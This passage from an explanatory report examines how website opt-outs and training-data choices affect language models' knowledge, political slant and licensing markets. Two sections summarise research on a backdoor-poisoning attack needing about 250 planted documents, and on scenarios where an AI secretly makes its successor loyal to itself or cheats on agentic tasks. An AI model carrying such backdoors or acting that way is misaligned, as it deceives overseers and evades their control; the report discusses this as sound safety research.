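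The gaps were clearer on Pinocchio, a set of factual questions. The model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suspect that tables are common on the scientific and medical sites that opt out, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. But even the model trained without the news publishers did no worse on political facts or on facts that had changed over time.

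#### Adding refused text later

A second experiment simulated a developer who gets access to material from opted-out sites late in training. It started with a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites and continued training for another 100 billion. One version trained only on permitted text, and the others also trained on opted-out sites on one subject.

| Refused text added | Test | Without it | With it |
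|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | PubMedQA, on medical research | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Medical | Pinocchio, on public health and science | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| News | Questions from Reuters articles | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Maths and science | SciQ, on school and college science | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Only the medical text raised the model's scores on both of its tests, and the evidence for this is thin. PubMedQA has 1,000 questions with expert answers, so a gain of 1.6 points is at most 16 more correct answers. In a shorter training run of 100 billion tokens, the medical text slightly lowered the PubMedQA score. The medical sites also supplied about ten times as much text as the news sites, so the experiment does not show that a page of medical text helps a model more than a page of news.

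### The Common Pile and Comma

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested a much stricter rule. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, using only works that were in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. This excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptations.

Finding such text takes care, because people often repost other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant, and a Creative Commons label on a web page may apply only to a photograph. Kandpal and colleagues therefore searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with open licences, checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, and kept only those where the licence covered all the content.

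The result looks very different from the web. In the training mix made from it, about a third of the tokens come from research papers, 13% from code, 13% from Stack Exchange and 9% from Wikipedia and its sister projects. News makes up 0.038%, even with each article repeated six times. The news comes from 20 outlets, such as Global Voices and Meduza, none of which is a large national newspaper. Personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport are also scarce.

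To test the effect of the data alone, they trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on their mix scored 40.8% on average, compared with 43.7% for the one trained on FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages. The two were about equal on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, but their mix was about eight points behind on each of two tests of practical common sense. In one of these, HellaSwag, the model has to pick the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene, so a model trained on research papers would plausibly do worse.

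They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The table compares them with other models of about the same size. HumanEval tests models on short programming tasks, and the last column shows the average score across eleven tests.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
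| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma matches its rivals on average, but this comparison makes the openly licensed data look better than it is. The rivals date from 2023 and early 2024, so Comma's developers could use newer methods for filtering and ordering text. The smaller experiment used the same methods for every collection, so its gap of about three points is a better estimate of how much performance a model loses by training on openly licensed data.

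#### Newer collections and stricter rules

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. It scored best among openly licensed models of its size, but below both Comma and the models trained on riskier data.

Some developers also exclude works under share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection centred on Dutch that leaves out such works in case a model trained on them counts as an adaptation. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange both use share-alike licences, and together such sources make up more than a fifth of Comma's mix. KL3M, an earlier English collection with the same rule, consists almost entirely of government documents. A model trained on it had the lowest score in Kandpal and colleagues'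 small experiment, at 36.2%.

### Apertus

Apertus is the largest public attempt to train a model without opted-out sites. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights and trained both on 15 trillion tokens. They removed sites that had opted out as of January 2025 from web crawls dating from 2013 to 2024. Unlike Comma's developers, they did not require an open licence for web pages, so they kept sites that had no opt-out.

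The closest comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1, which comes in the same two sizes and was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The scores below are for the models before either developer tuned them to work as chatbots.

| Model | Language understanding (average) | Factual knowledge (average) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
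| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |

The smaller Apertus does about as well as its rival, but the larger one is almost eight points behind on facts. This may be because a large model can remember more, so it loses more when text is missing. If so, the small experiments underestimate the harm from opt-outs.

A problem with the training itself is at least as likely a cause. Both versions of Apertus learned from nearly the same text, yet the larger one scored only two points higher on facts, compared with a gain of more than 13 for Llama. The larger Apertus did worse than the smaller one on questions about Switzerland. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that a tight schedule kept them from finding the best learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

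Apertus also differs from Llama in ways that have little to do with consent. About 40% of its training text is in languages other than English, which leaves less room for facts that appear mainly in English. The multilingual text helped the larger Apertus get the best score of any model tested on XCOPA, a multilingual test of everyday reasoning. Its developers also used a training method that makes it harder for the model to memorise passages word for word. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot show how much the 8% loss of English text mattered.

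### Why the true cost could be higher

Tests on small models can understate the value of missing text, because small models remember little of what they read. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 factual questions from New York Times articles, each with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Their 1.5-billion-weight model scored 28.9% when trained on the full collection and 27.5% when trained without opted-out sites. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 89.8% without seeing the articles. The 1.4-point gap between the small model's scores could be much wider in a large model.

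The tests are also old. HellaSwag dates from 2019 and MMLU from 2020, and both mostly cover knowledge found on many websites. They cannot measure whether a model can recall what a city council decided last month or interpret a new medical guideline.

Copies on other sites also reduce the loss. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. After Fan and colleagues removed the sites that had opted out, the figure was still 0.267%. One remaining page, on a personal blog, reposted a whole article about Google's quantum computing laboratory. The experiments therefore measure the effect of removing a newspaper's own site while some of its reporting remains elsewhere in the data. If the sites that repost and quote that reporting also opted out, the loss could be greater.

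Permitted data is most likely to have a serious gap in recent news. Most of the text in these experiments was published before refusals became common, so other sites had years to copy and summarise it. A story published yesterday behind a firewall has far fewer copies. Retrieval can make up for that only if the AI company's fetcher can reach the page.

These experiments also cover only refusals in robots.txt. The 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted far more of C4's text than robots.txt did. A developer who respected both would lose several times as much text as Fan and colleagues removed, and none of these experiments tested a loss that large.

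### Is the gap with leading models due to data or compute?

Comma's data licences account for only a minor part of its gap with stronger models. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, Qwen3 8B used about 20 times as much computing power as the longer Comma run. Qwen3 scored 13.9 points higher than Comma on average, while DeepSeek LLM, which used about as much computing power as Comma, scored only 1.4 points higher. On those figures, unlicensed data explains about a tenth of the gap with Qwen3. The rest comes from more training, more text and better methods.

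But Comma's developers could not have closed the gap just by buying more computing power. After filtering, the Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens of distinct text. To train on 36 trillion tokens, they would have had to show the model each text almost 80 times on average. The longer Comma run already used some sources 16 times, and each repetition helps less. A strict licence rule therefore does little harm to a small model but limits how large a training run is worth paying for.

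Removing only opted-out sites does not prevent large-scale training, at least not yet. After this filtering, Apertus's developers still had enough text to train on 15 trillion tokens, the same scale as Llama 3.1.

The leading commercial models of late 2026 are far ahead of both Comma and Apertus. Their developers do not publish enough about their data or computing power for outsiders to work out how much of that lead comes from text that Apertus left out. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads a year after its launch, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its ability to compete. The Swiss AI Initiative, the project behind Apertus, has since announced Apertus 1.5, which adds reasoning and accepts other inputs besides text. These additions address weaknesses that have little to do with which websites opted out.

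### Can other data fill the gaps?

Synthetic data, text written by AI models, works best for skills a model can learn from exercises. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combines permissively licensed text with a large share of synthetic and human-written exercises in maths, reasoning and following instructions. Models trained on it did better than those trained on other permissive collections. In maths and code, one of them matched or beat SmolLM2, a model trained with unlicensed text and much more computing power.

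It is less clear whether synthetic data solves the problem of consent. If a model trained on unlicensed books writes the exercises, some of what it learned from those books may pass into the new model. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of the Common Pile because it is unsettled whether such a model's output can be openly licensed. Synthetic text also can't replace reporting. A model can generate many algebra problems, but it needs someone's account to describe what happened at a trial.

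Licensed text could supply that reporting, though there is little public evidence of how much it improves a model. Fan and colleagues added refused text late in training, and their results are a rough guide to what a developer might gain from a licence. They suggest that a developer with a limited budget should license text from medical publishers first, and that old news articles would do little for general test scores. A publisher's newest articles may be worth more, but the experiment did not include them.

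Licensing enough text to replace the whole web would be too expensive. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. Openly licensed text is free and its supply is growing, with about half of the Common Pile dating from 2020 or later. But more research papers and code would not give Comma the blogs, hobby sites and local news that it lacks.

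## How do changes in training sources change what models say and do?

Changing a model's training text can change the opinions in its output and its behaviour, as well as its knowledge. Researchers have shown this by adding or removing documents on purpose. But no published study appears to have measured whether real opt-outs have made a model more slanted or changed its behaviour.

Opt-outs can affect what a model says and does only if they change the mix of training sources, the new mix changes the model, and that change survives further training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

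| Step | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs change the mix | Counts of sites that refuse crawlers and of pages in web crawls | Strong for news, thin for other subjects |
| The mix changes the model | Experiments that add or remove chosen documents | Strong that it can happen, weak on how much opt-outs would do |
| The change survives later training | Experiments on small models and tests of commercial ones | Mixed |

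### Public broadcasters are vanishing from web crawls

Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, and a similar gap has opened among state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb collections for pages from outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. They separated editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, from controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

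Much of the change came in two sudden shifts. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues infer from the page counts that the second shift happened because publishers opted out, which is plausible.

The 93% is less alarming when state media is measured as a share of all English pages. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of those pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The training data of a model trained only on the 2025 crawl would include slightly more controlled state media than that of one trained on the 2013 crawl, but almost nothing from independent public broadcasters. Most developers also use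 older crawls, which still contain those broadcasters' pages.

The ratings also affect the result. Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings to every year, although the US agency that runs Voice of America had only just moved from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

State media matter more in languages with little other text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in the multilingual collection, and controlled outlets account for almost 60% of the state media pages in each language. If a few independent sites in such a language refused crawlers, state media's share could rise a great deal.

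### State-coordinated media in China

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, provides the most thorough evidence that news sources affect a model's political answers. Five of its six studies concern China. The paper defines state-coordinated media as news that the state scripts or selects.

#### How the researchers found it

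The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They compared these with about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared enough five-word sequences that readers would generally suspect copying.

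About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what commercial models had memorised. They took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave each model the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of general Chinese web text. The models had therefore probably seen this material in training.

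#### What further training did

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights whose original training data included little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics from the same dates, and a third on a random selection of other Chinese web pages. They then gave each version standard follow-up training in English.

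The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared the answers with the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the extra text had made no difference. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect.

The original model answered that China was an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country. A version trained on the same number of random web pages still answered that China was an autocracy.

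The comparison with unscripted news is convincing because it shows that the effect does not come simply from training on Chinese text or on text about Chinese politics. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to commercial models, because the researchers trained a small model on one kind of text at the end of its pretraining, whereas a commercial developer mixes such text with trillions of other tokens.

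#### How answers differed by language

The extra training affected answers in Chinese most and had a weaker effect in languages that share some Chinese characters, such as Japanese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that were not about China. Claude and newer GPT models showed the same pattern, including on questions from real users, although another AI model judged those answers.

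The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. When a country had little press freedom, models tended to describe its government more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests on current models and found a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The newer models had also memorised more of the state-coordinated phrases.

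These comparisons between languages do not prove that state media caused the difference. People who write in Chinese may view the government more favourably for other reasons, and censorship removes criticism that a model could otherwise have learned from. A developer's own rules can also affect a model's answers. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* cautions that the effects of training data, language and moderation are hard to separate from outside.

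Chinese regulation is an unlikely explanation here because the commercial models Waight and colleagues tested were made by OpenAI and Anthropic, both US companies. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes how Chinese developers must restrict politically sensitive content, so regulation is a much better explanation for their models. In Messing's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

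Waight and colleagues note that state outlets often have no paywall, while major independent publishers are trying to keep their work out of AI training. Opt-outs could therefore increase the influence of state media. But their experiment tested the effect of adding state media to a model's training, not of removing independent news.

### Do propaganda networks change AI answers?

Some propaganda networks publish so much that people worry AI models will absorb it. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat, a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, cites the network as a reason to filter Russian state propaganda out of training data. The model's developers also filter Russian text by topic, because Russia's suppression of opposing views can make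 even ordinary web pages lean towards the state's version of events.

Reports differ on how well chatbots handle foreign propaganda. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews, July 2026) reported that chatbots were using a banned Russian source. A month later, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but that AI summaries above search results did worse.

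Greene and Shapiro (2026) most directly challenge the alarm about Kremlin propaganda in chatbots in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*. They built a system for testing models on a large scale and found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested. When they did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier researchers overstated the problem mainly because they tested few models on few questions.

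These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a chatbot can sometimes cite a sanctioned outlet and still rarely repeat its claims. The larger study is the better guide to how often it happens. But testing a chatbot's answers cannot show how propaganda affected it during training. A cited article usually reached the chatbot through retrieval, and a chatbot may debunk a false story because of later training. There is little sign so far that flooding the web with propaganda has made leading chatbots pro-Russian.

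Retrieval alone can change a model's answers. Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories and let them retrieve articles from state media. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media was retrieved, especially when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Retrieving from Wikipedia usually made answers more accurate, but state media made them less accurate in half of the 16 set-ups and more accurate in only two. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, which favours Wikipedia, and the models date from 2024. Still, if independent sites block an AI company's fetcher and state outlets do not, its chatbot's answers could change without any new training.

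### A few hundred planted documents

A small number of documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included malicious documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 documents compromised models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data.

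The result concerns backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. It does not show that 250 articles could change what a model generally says about the war in Ukraine. The result also suggests that opt-outs have little effect on the risk of backdoors. If the number of planted documents needed hardly depends on the amount of clean text, losing some reputable sites makes an attack neither much easier nor much harder.

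### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning a subject if it removes nearly all the text on that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They tested the models for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using relatively harmless questions.

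The filter removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models' ignorance also persisted through further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could resist. But the filtered models could still answer the questions when given a passage containing the answer, so filtering does not stop a model from using information it finds through retrieval.

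Opt-outs remove a similar share of English educational text but barely affect models' scores on general tests, because other sites on the same subjects remain in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed documents by topic, whichever site they came from.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens about medicine, which served as a harmless test subject. This did less damage to other abilities than filtering entire documents. Token filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. For the largest, it slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. This supports the concern that tests on small models understate what larger ones lose, although a medical site's opt-out removes far less than a filter designed to catch all medical text.

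Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made it easier to get a model to misbehave, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge. If they are right, a model might not become more polite if an abusive forum opted out.

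### How stories about AI affect a model's conduct

A model also learns from novels, news and research papers how an AI is supposed to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the model's own behavior. The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

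The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model picked the harmful action before any later training. The first column covers scenarios like those in the added documents, and the second covers scenarios for which the researchers wrote no documents.

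| Text about AI | Similar scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added accounts of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added accounts of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action 50% of the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The bad examples also made no difference in the second set of scenarios.

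Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting in the world, and these models are far smaller than leading commercial ones. The added documents were unusually well targeted, with thousands written for each of the similar scenarios.

Nobody appears to have measured how opt-outs change the portrayal of AI in training data. A newspaper that refuses crawlers withholds its reports of both AI failures and AI successes, so even the direction of the effect is hard to guess.

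### Does later training undo the change?

Later training weakens some effects of pretraining but does not reliably erase them. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same later training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary text still picked the harmful action in 34% of the similar scenarios, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included good examples.

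The model trained on examples of bad behaviour ended up less harmful than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they instead added the examples near the end of pretraining, some of the harm could last. The timing of training data may therefore matter as well as the amount.

A model's good behaviour in conversation can hide problems in other settings. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chat-like tests but not when it carried out tasks as an agent. Anthropic's researchers fixed this by training the model on documents that broke the association between cheating on tasks and bad behaviour in general.

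The later training in these experiments was simpler than what leading developers do. Tice and colleagues did not use the long reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, that these developers now rely on. But Waight and colleagues found the differences between languages in finished commercial models, which had already been through their developers' later training, and Messing found them in newer models as well.

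### What would a test of real opt-outs look like?

In the experiments with state media, planted documents, biology and stories about AI, researchers chose which text to add or remove. Website owners who opt out remove many subjects and opinions at once, without trying to produce a particular effect.

Two studies come close to measuring the effect of real opt-outs on a model's slant or behaviour. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti grouped about 15,200 sites by whether US Democrats or Republicans shared their links more often, then compared the groups' robots.txt files. They also examined which words appear together in FineWeb pages from sites with a known political leaning. This describes the training data but not the behaviour of a model trained on it.

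Fan and colleagues compared models trained with and without opted-out sites and found a small drop in resistance to false claims. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that opt-outs affect what a model accepts as true, but their tests covered knowledge and reasoning, not political slant or behavior.

Researchers could test this directly by giving both models in such a pair the same later training, then asking them the same political questions in several languages and setting them the same tasks as agents. The experiment would be expensive because the models would have to be large enough to give meaningful answers. Comparing existing commercial models would be cheaper but much less informative, because they differ in many ways besides their sources.

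No one has yet run that test, but opt-outs seem unlikely to have a large effect on models' general political answers in English, because many sources remain and the change in state media amounts to a fraction of a percent of all pages. Opt-outs could matter more for recent news, or for politics in a language where a government's own outlets supply much of the text.

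## Who gains control when training data needs permission?

When training data needs permission, most of the control goes to companies that can withhold large amounts of data, such as large publishers and Reddit. Writers, photographers and musicians rarely negotiate with AI companies themselves, and there is little public evidence that much of the licensing money reaches them. Large AI companies can afford licences more easily than startups, but they also gain the most from free data because they have the computing power to use it.

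### What AI companies pay for

Rob Kelly, a podcaster who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, has logged 99 AI licensing deals, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training. Kelly thinks training is now the emphasis of only 40% to 50% of deals, as more of the money goes to retrieval. A deal can include training without emphasizing it, so training may have declined less than these figures suggest.

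The table shows some of the main deals. The prices come mostly from press reports, because the contracts are secret.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years | Access to paywalled articles and the right to summarise them in answers |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Articles for Meta's AI products |
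| People Inc. (magazines) | Meta | Undisclosed flat fee | Unlimited access |
| Reach (newspapers) | Amazon | Undisclosed, based on use | Articles for the Nova model and the Alexa assistant |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Polling data for Election Night 2026 |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year | Organised access to users' posts, including for training |
| HarperCollins (books) | Microsoft | $5,000 per title | Training on selected non-fiction for three years |
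| Getty Images | Perplexity | Undisclosed | Images to display with answers |
| Universal Music | Stability AI | Undisclosed | Joint development of music tools |
| Lionsgate (film) | Runway | Undisclosed | Training a custom video model on Lionsgate's library |

Meta has been one of the busiest buyers. It signed seven deals in December 2025, including ones with CNN and Fox News, and has since added Condé Nast, as Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. People Inc. made $52.7 million from "licensing and other" in the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, but it did not give a figure for AI alone.

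In November 2026, Anthropic licensed data from the Associated Press, its first payment to a news publisher, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Media executives had said in August that Anthropic relied on fair use and planned no such deals. The known terms cover polling data, not the agency's archive, so the deal is poor evidence that Anthropic has started paying for training text. Google announced AI deals with publishers in December 2025 but described them as extensions of existing partnerships and did not mention licensing, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026).

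These sums are small for a large publisher. News Corp's two deals bring in up to $100 million a year, or about 1% of its annual revenue, based on its latest quarter. Kelly points out that almost all of a licence fee is profit, since the publisher has already paid for the articles.

Unresolved court cases may also be holding back the market for training data. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that few companies want to build a payment system for something a judge might soon declare free.

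### How much reaches the people who made the work?

Reddit's users get nothing from its data deals, although they wrote the posts. Sag explains that users keep their copyright but give Reddit a licence that lets it sell the posts for AI training. He concludes that AI companies pay Reddit mainly for reliable access, because Reddit does not own the copyright and could not sue them for infringement. Investors still treat the posts as a valuable asset. In August 2026, Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced no new data deals, even though quarterly sales had risen 61% to $805 million, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

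Book authors have done better in at least one case. HarperCollins asked its authors for permission and offered those who agreed half of the $5,000 fee. The French newspaper Le Monde has said it gives its journalists a quarter of its AI revenue. Comparable figures for musicians and film crews do not appear to be public.

Smaller publishers often have no money from AI training to share. Techstrong, which publishes technology news, has "never received a dollar" from an AI company for training, according to its *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (2026). Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the weakest position because they lack large publishers' lawyers, while the smallest publishers mostly want AI services to help readers find them. Joining a payment scheme may not help. As far as Kelly knew, ProRata, an AI company that promises to share revenue with publishers, had not paid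 them by September 2026.

### The companies in the middle

Cloudflare and a few hosting companies decide whether crawlers get access when a site owner makes no choice. This gives small sites a protection they could not have negotiated, but it also lets Cloudflare influence which crawlers get in and how they pay. A crawler's operator may now have to deal with Cloudflare as well as the sites it wants to crawl.

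Other middlemen, such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily, scrape the web and sell the results to AI companies, investment firms and advertising agencies without involving publishers. Pachal cites a rough estimate that this market is worth about $1 billion and notes that little of the money reaches publishers. The market suggests that some companies will pay for web content. It also makes a publisher's refusal to sell less effective, because an AI company can buy the content from a scraper instead.

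### Why publishers can hardly refuse Google

Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, according to the country's Competition and Markets Authority. A newspaper that blocks Google's crawler to keep its articles out of Google's AI answers therefore loses a major source of readers.

The UK was the first country to act. The CMA had already given Google strategic market status, a designation for firms with substantial and entrenched market power that allows the regulator to set rules for them. The CMA's June 2026 order requires the opt-out from AI features, clear links to sources in AI answers and, after a consultation, an opt-out from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Google has nine months to implement everything. It must also give publishers data on how users engage with their content in AI features, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps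 in the right direction*.

The order does not require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations. If it does not, the CMA may take further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value". Later in June, the CMA also required Google to rank search results, including AI Overviews, fairly. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer its new controls worldwide.

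The European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google in December 2025 but had not announced a decision by early December 2026. The Commission could impose binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. On October 29, 2026, five French publishing and marketing groups added a complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. The groups have not published the complaint, and their public statement gives no figures for lost traffic.

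In a questionnaire, the Commission asks publishers whether they plan to use Google's new opt-out and which commercial factors affect that decision (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). These are sensible questions, because a right to refuse is worth little if publishers cannot afford to use it. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, but its findings did not include AI Overviews (Rijo, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, 2026).

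### Do publishers have bargaining power?

The EU's Advocate General Szpunar wrote in his opinion in the Google case that his reading of the law would leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position". He reasoned that chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news, so publishers can sell their articles if they are able to withhold them.

Schrepel, a competition law scholar, replies that no competition authority has found that publishers have this power. Since 2020, the European Commission and the national authorities of France, Germany, Spain and the UK have examined dealings between press publishers and Google. Szpunar cites none of them. Schrepel counts 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. He accepts that lacking a source does not make those claims wrong.

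His main objection concerns what each side can do if they fail to agree, which economists call the outside option. A publisher that blocks Google's crawler risks disappearing from the search engine that brings most of its readers, while Google can answer the same question from another publisher's article. Szpunar acknowledged that blocking these crawlers may affect a site's place in search results, but he used this only to show that leaving a site open does not amount to consent.

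Schrepel's objection is convincing for Google. It is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, because a publisher can block their crawlers and still appear in Google's results. The UK order should weaken the objection for Google too, if publishers can opt out of AI answers without losing their search ranking. But any AI company can still replace one newspaper's account of an event with another's. That helps explain why Anthropic's first news deal was for live polling data, which few others could supply.

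Publishers could bargain better if they withheld permission together. More than 40 organisations, including The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist, joined the publishers' coalition SPUR in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). The coalition wants common standards for licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). If members also agreed on prices, they might break competition law.

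### Can licensing cover the whole web?

Sag calls clearing rights for the whole web "literally impossible" in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. He argues that a training set is valuable as a whole but any one page adds almost nothing, so finding a page's owner and agreeing a price would cost more than the permission is worth.

Deals with large publishers avoid that problem, but they supply too little text. Sag and a co-author calculated that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. Even then, the text would lack the variety of the web.

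Some people hope for a body like ASCAP, which licenses songs for thousands of US composers and divides the fees. ASCAP can divide them because it has data on which songs people play. Sag points out that nobody can reliably trace which texts influenced a model's answer, so an equivalent body for AI would have to divide the money equally among everyone. Most shares would be too small to send. ASCAP does not pay less than $1 by direct deposit or $100 by cheque.

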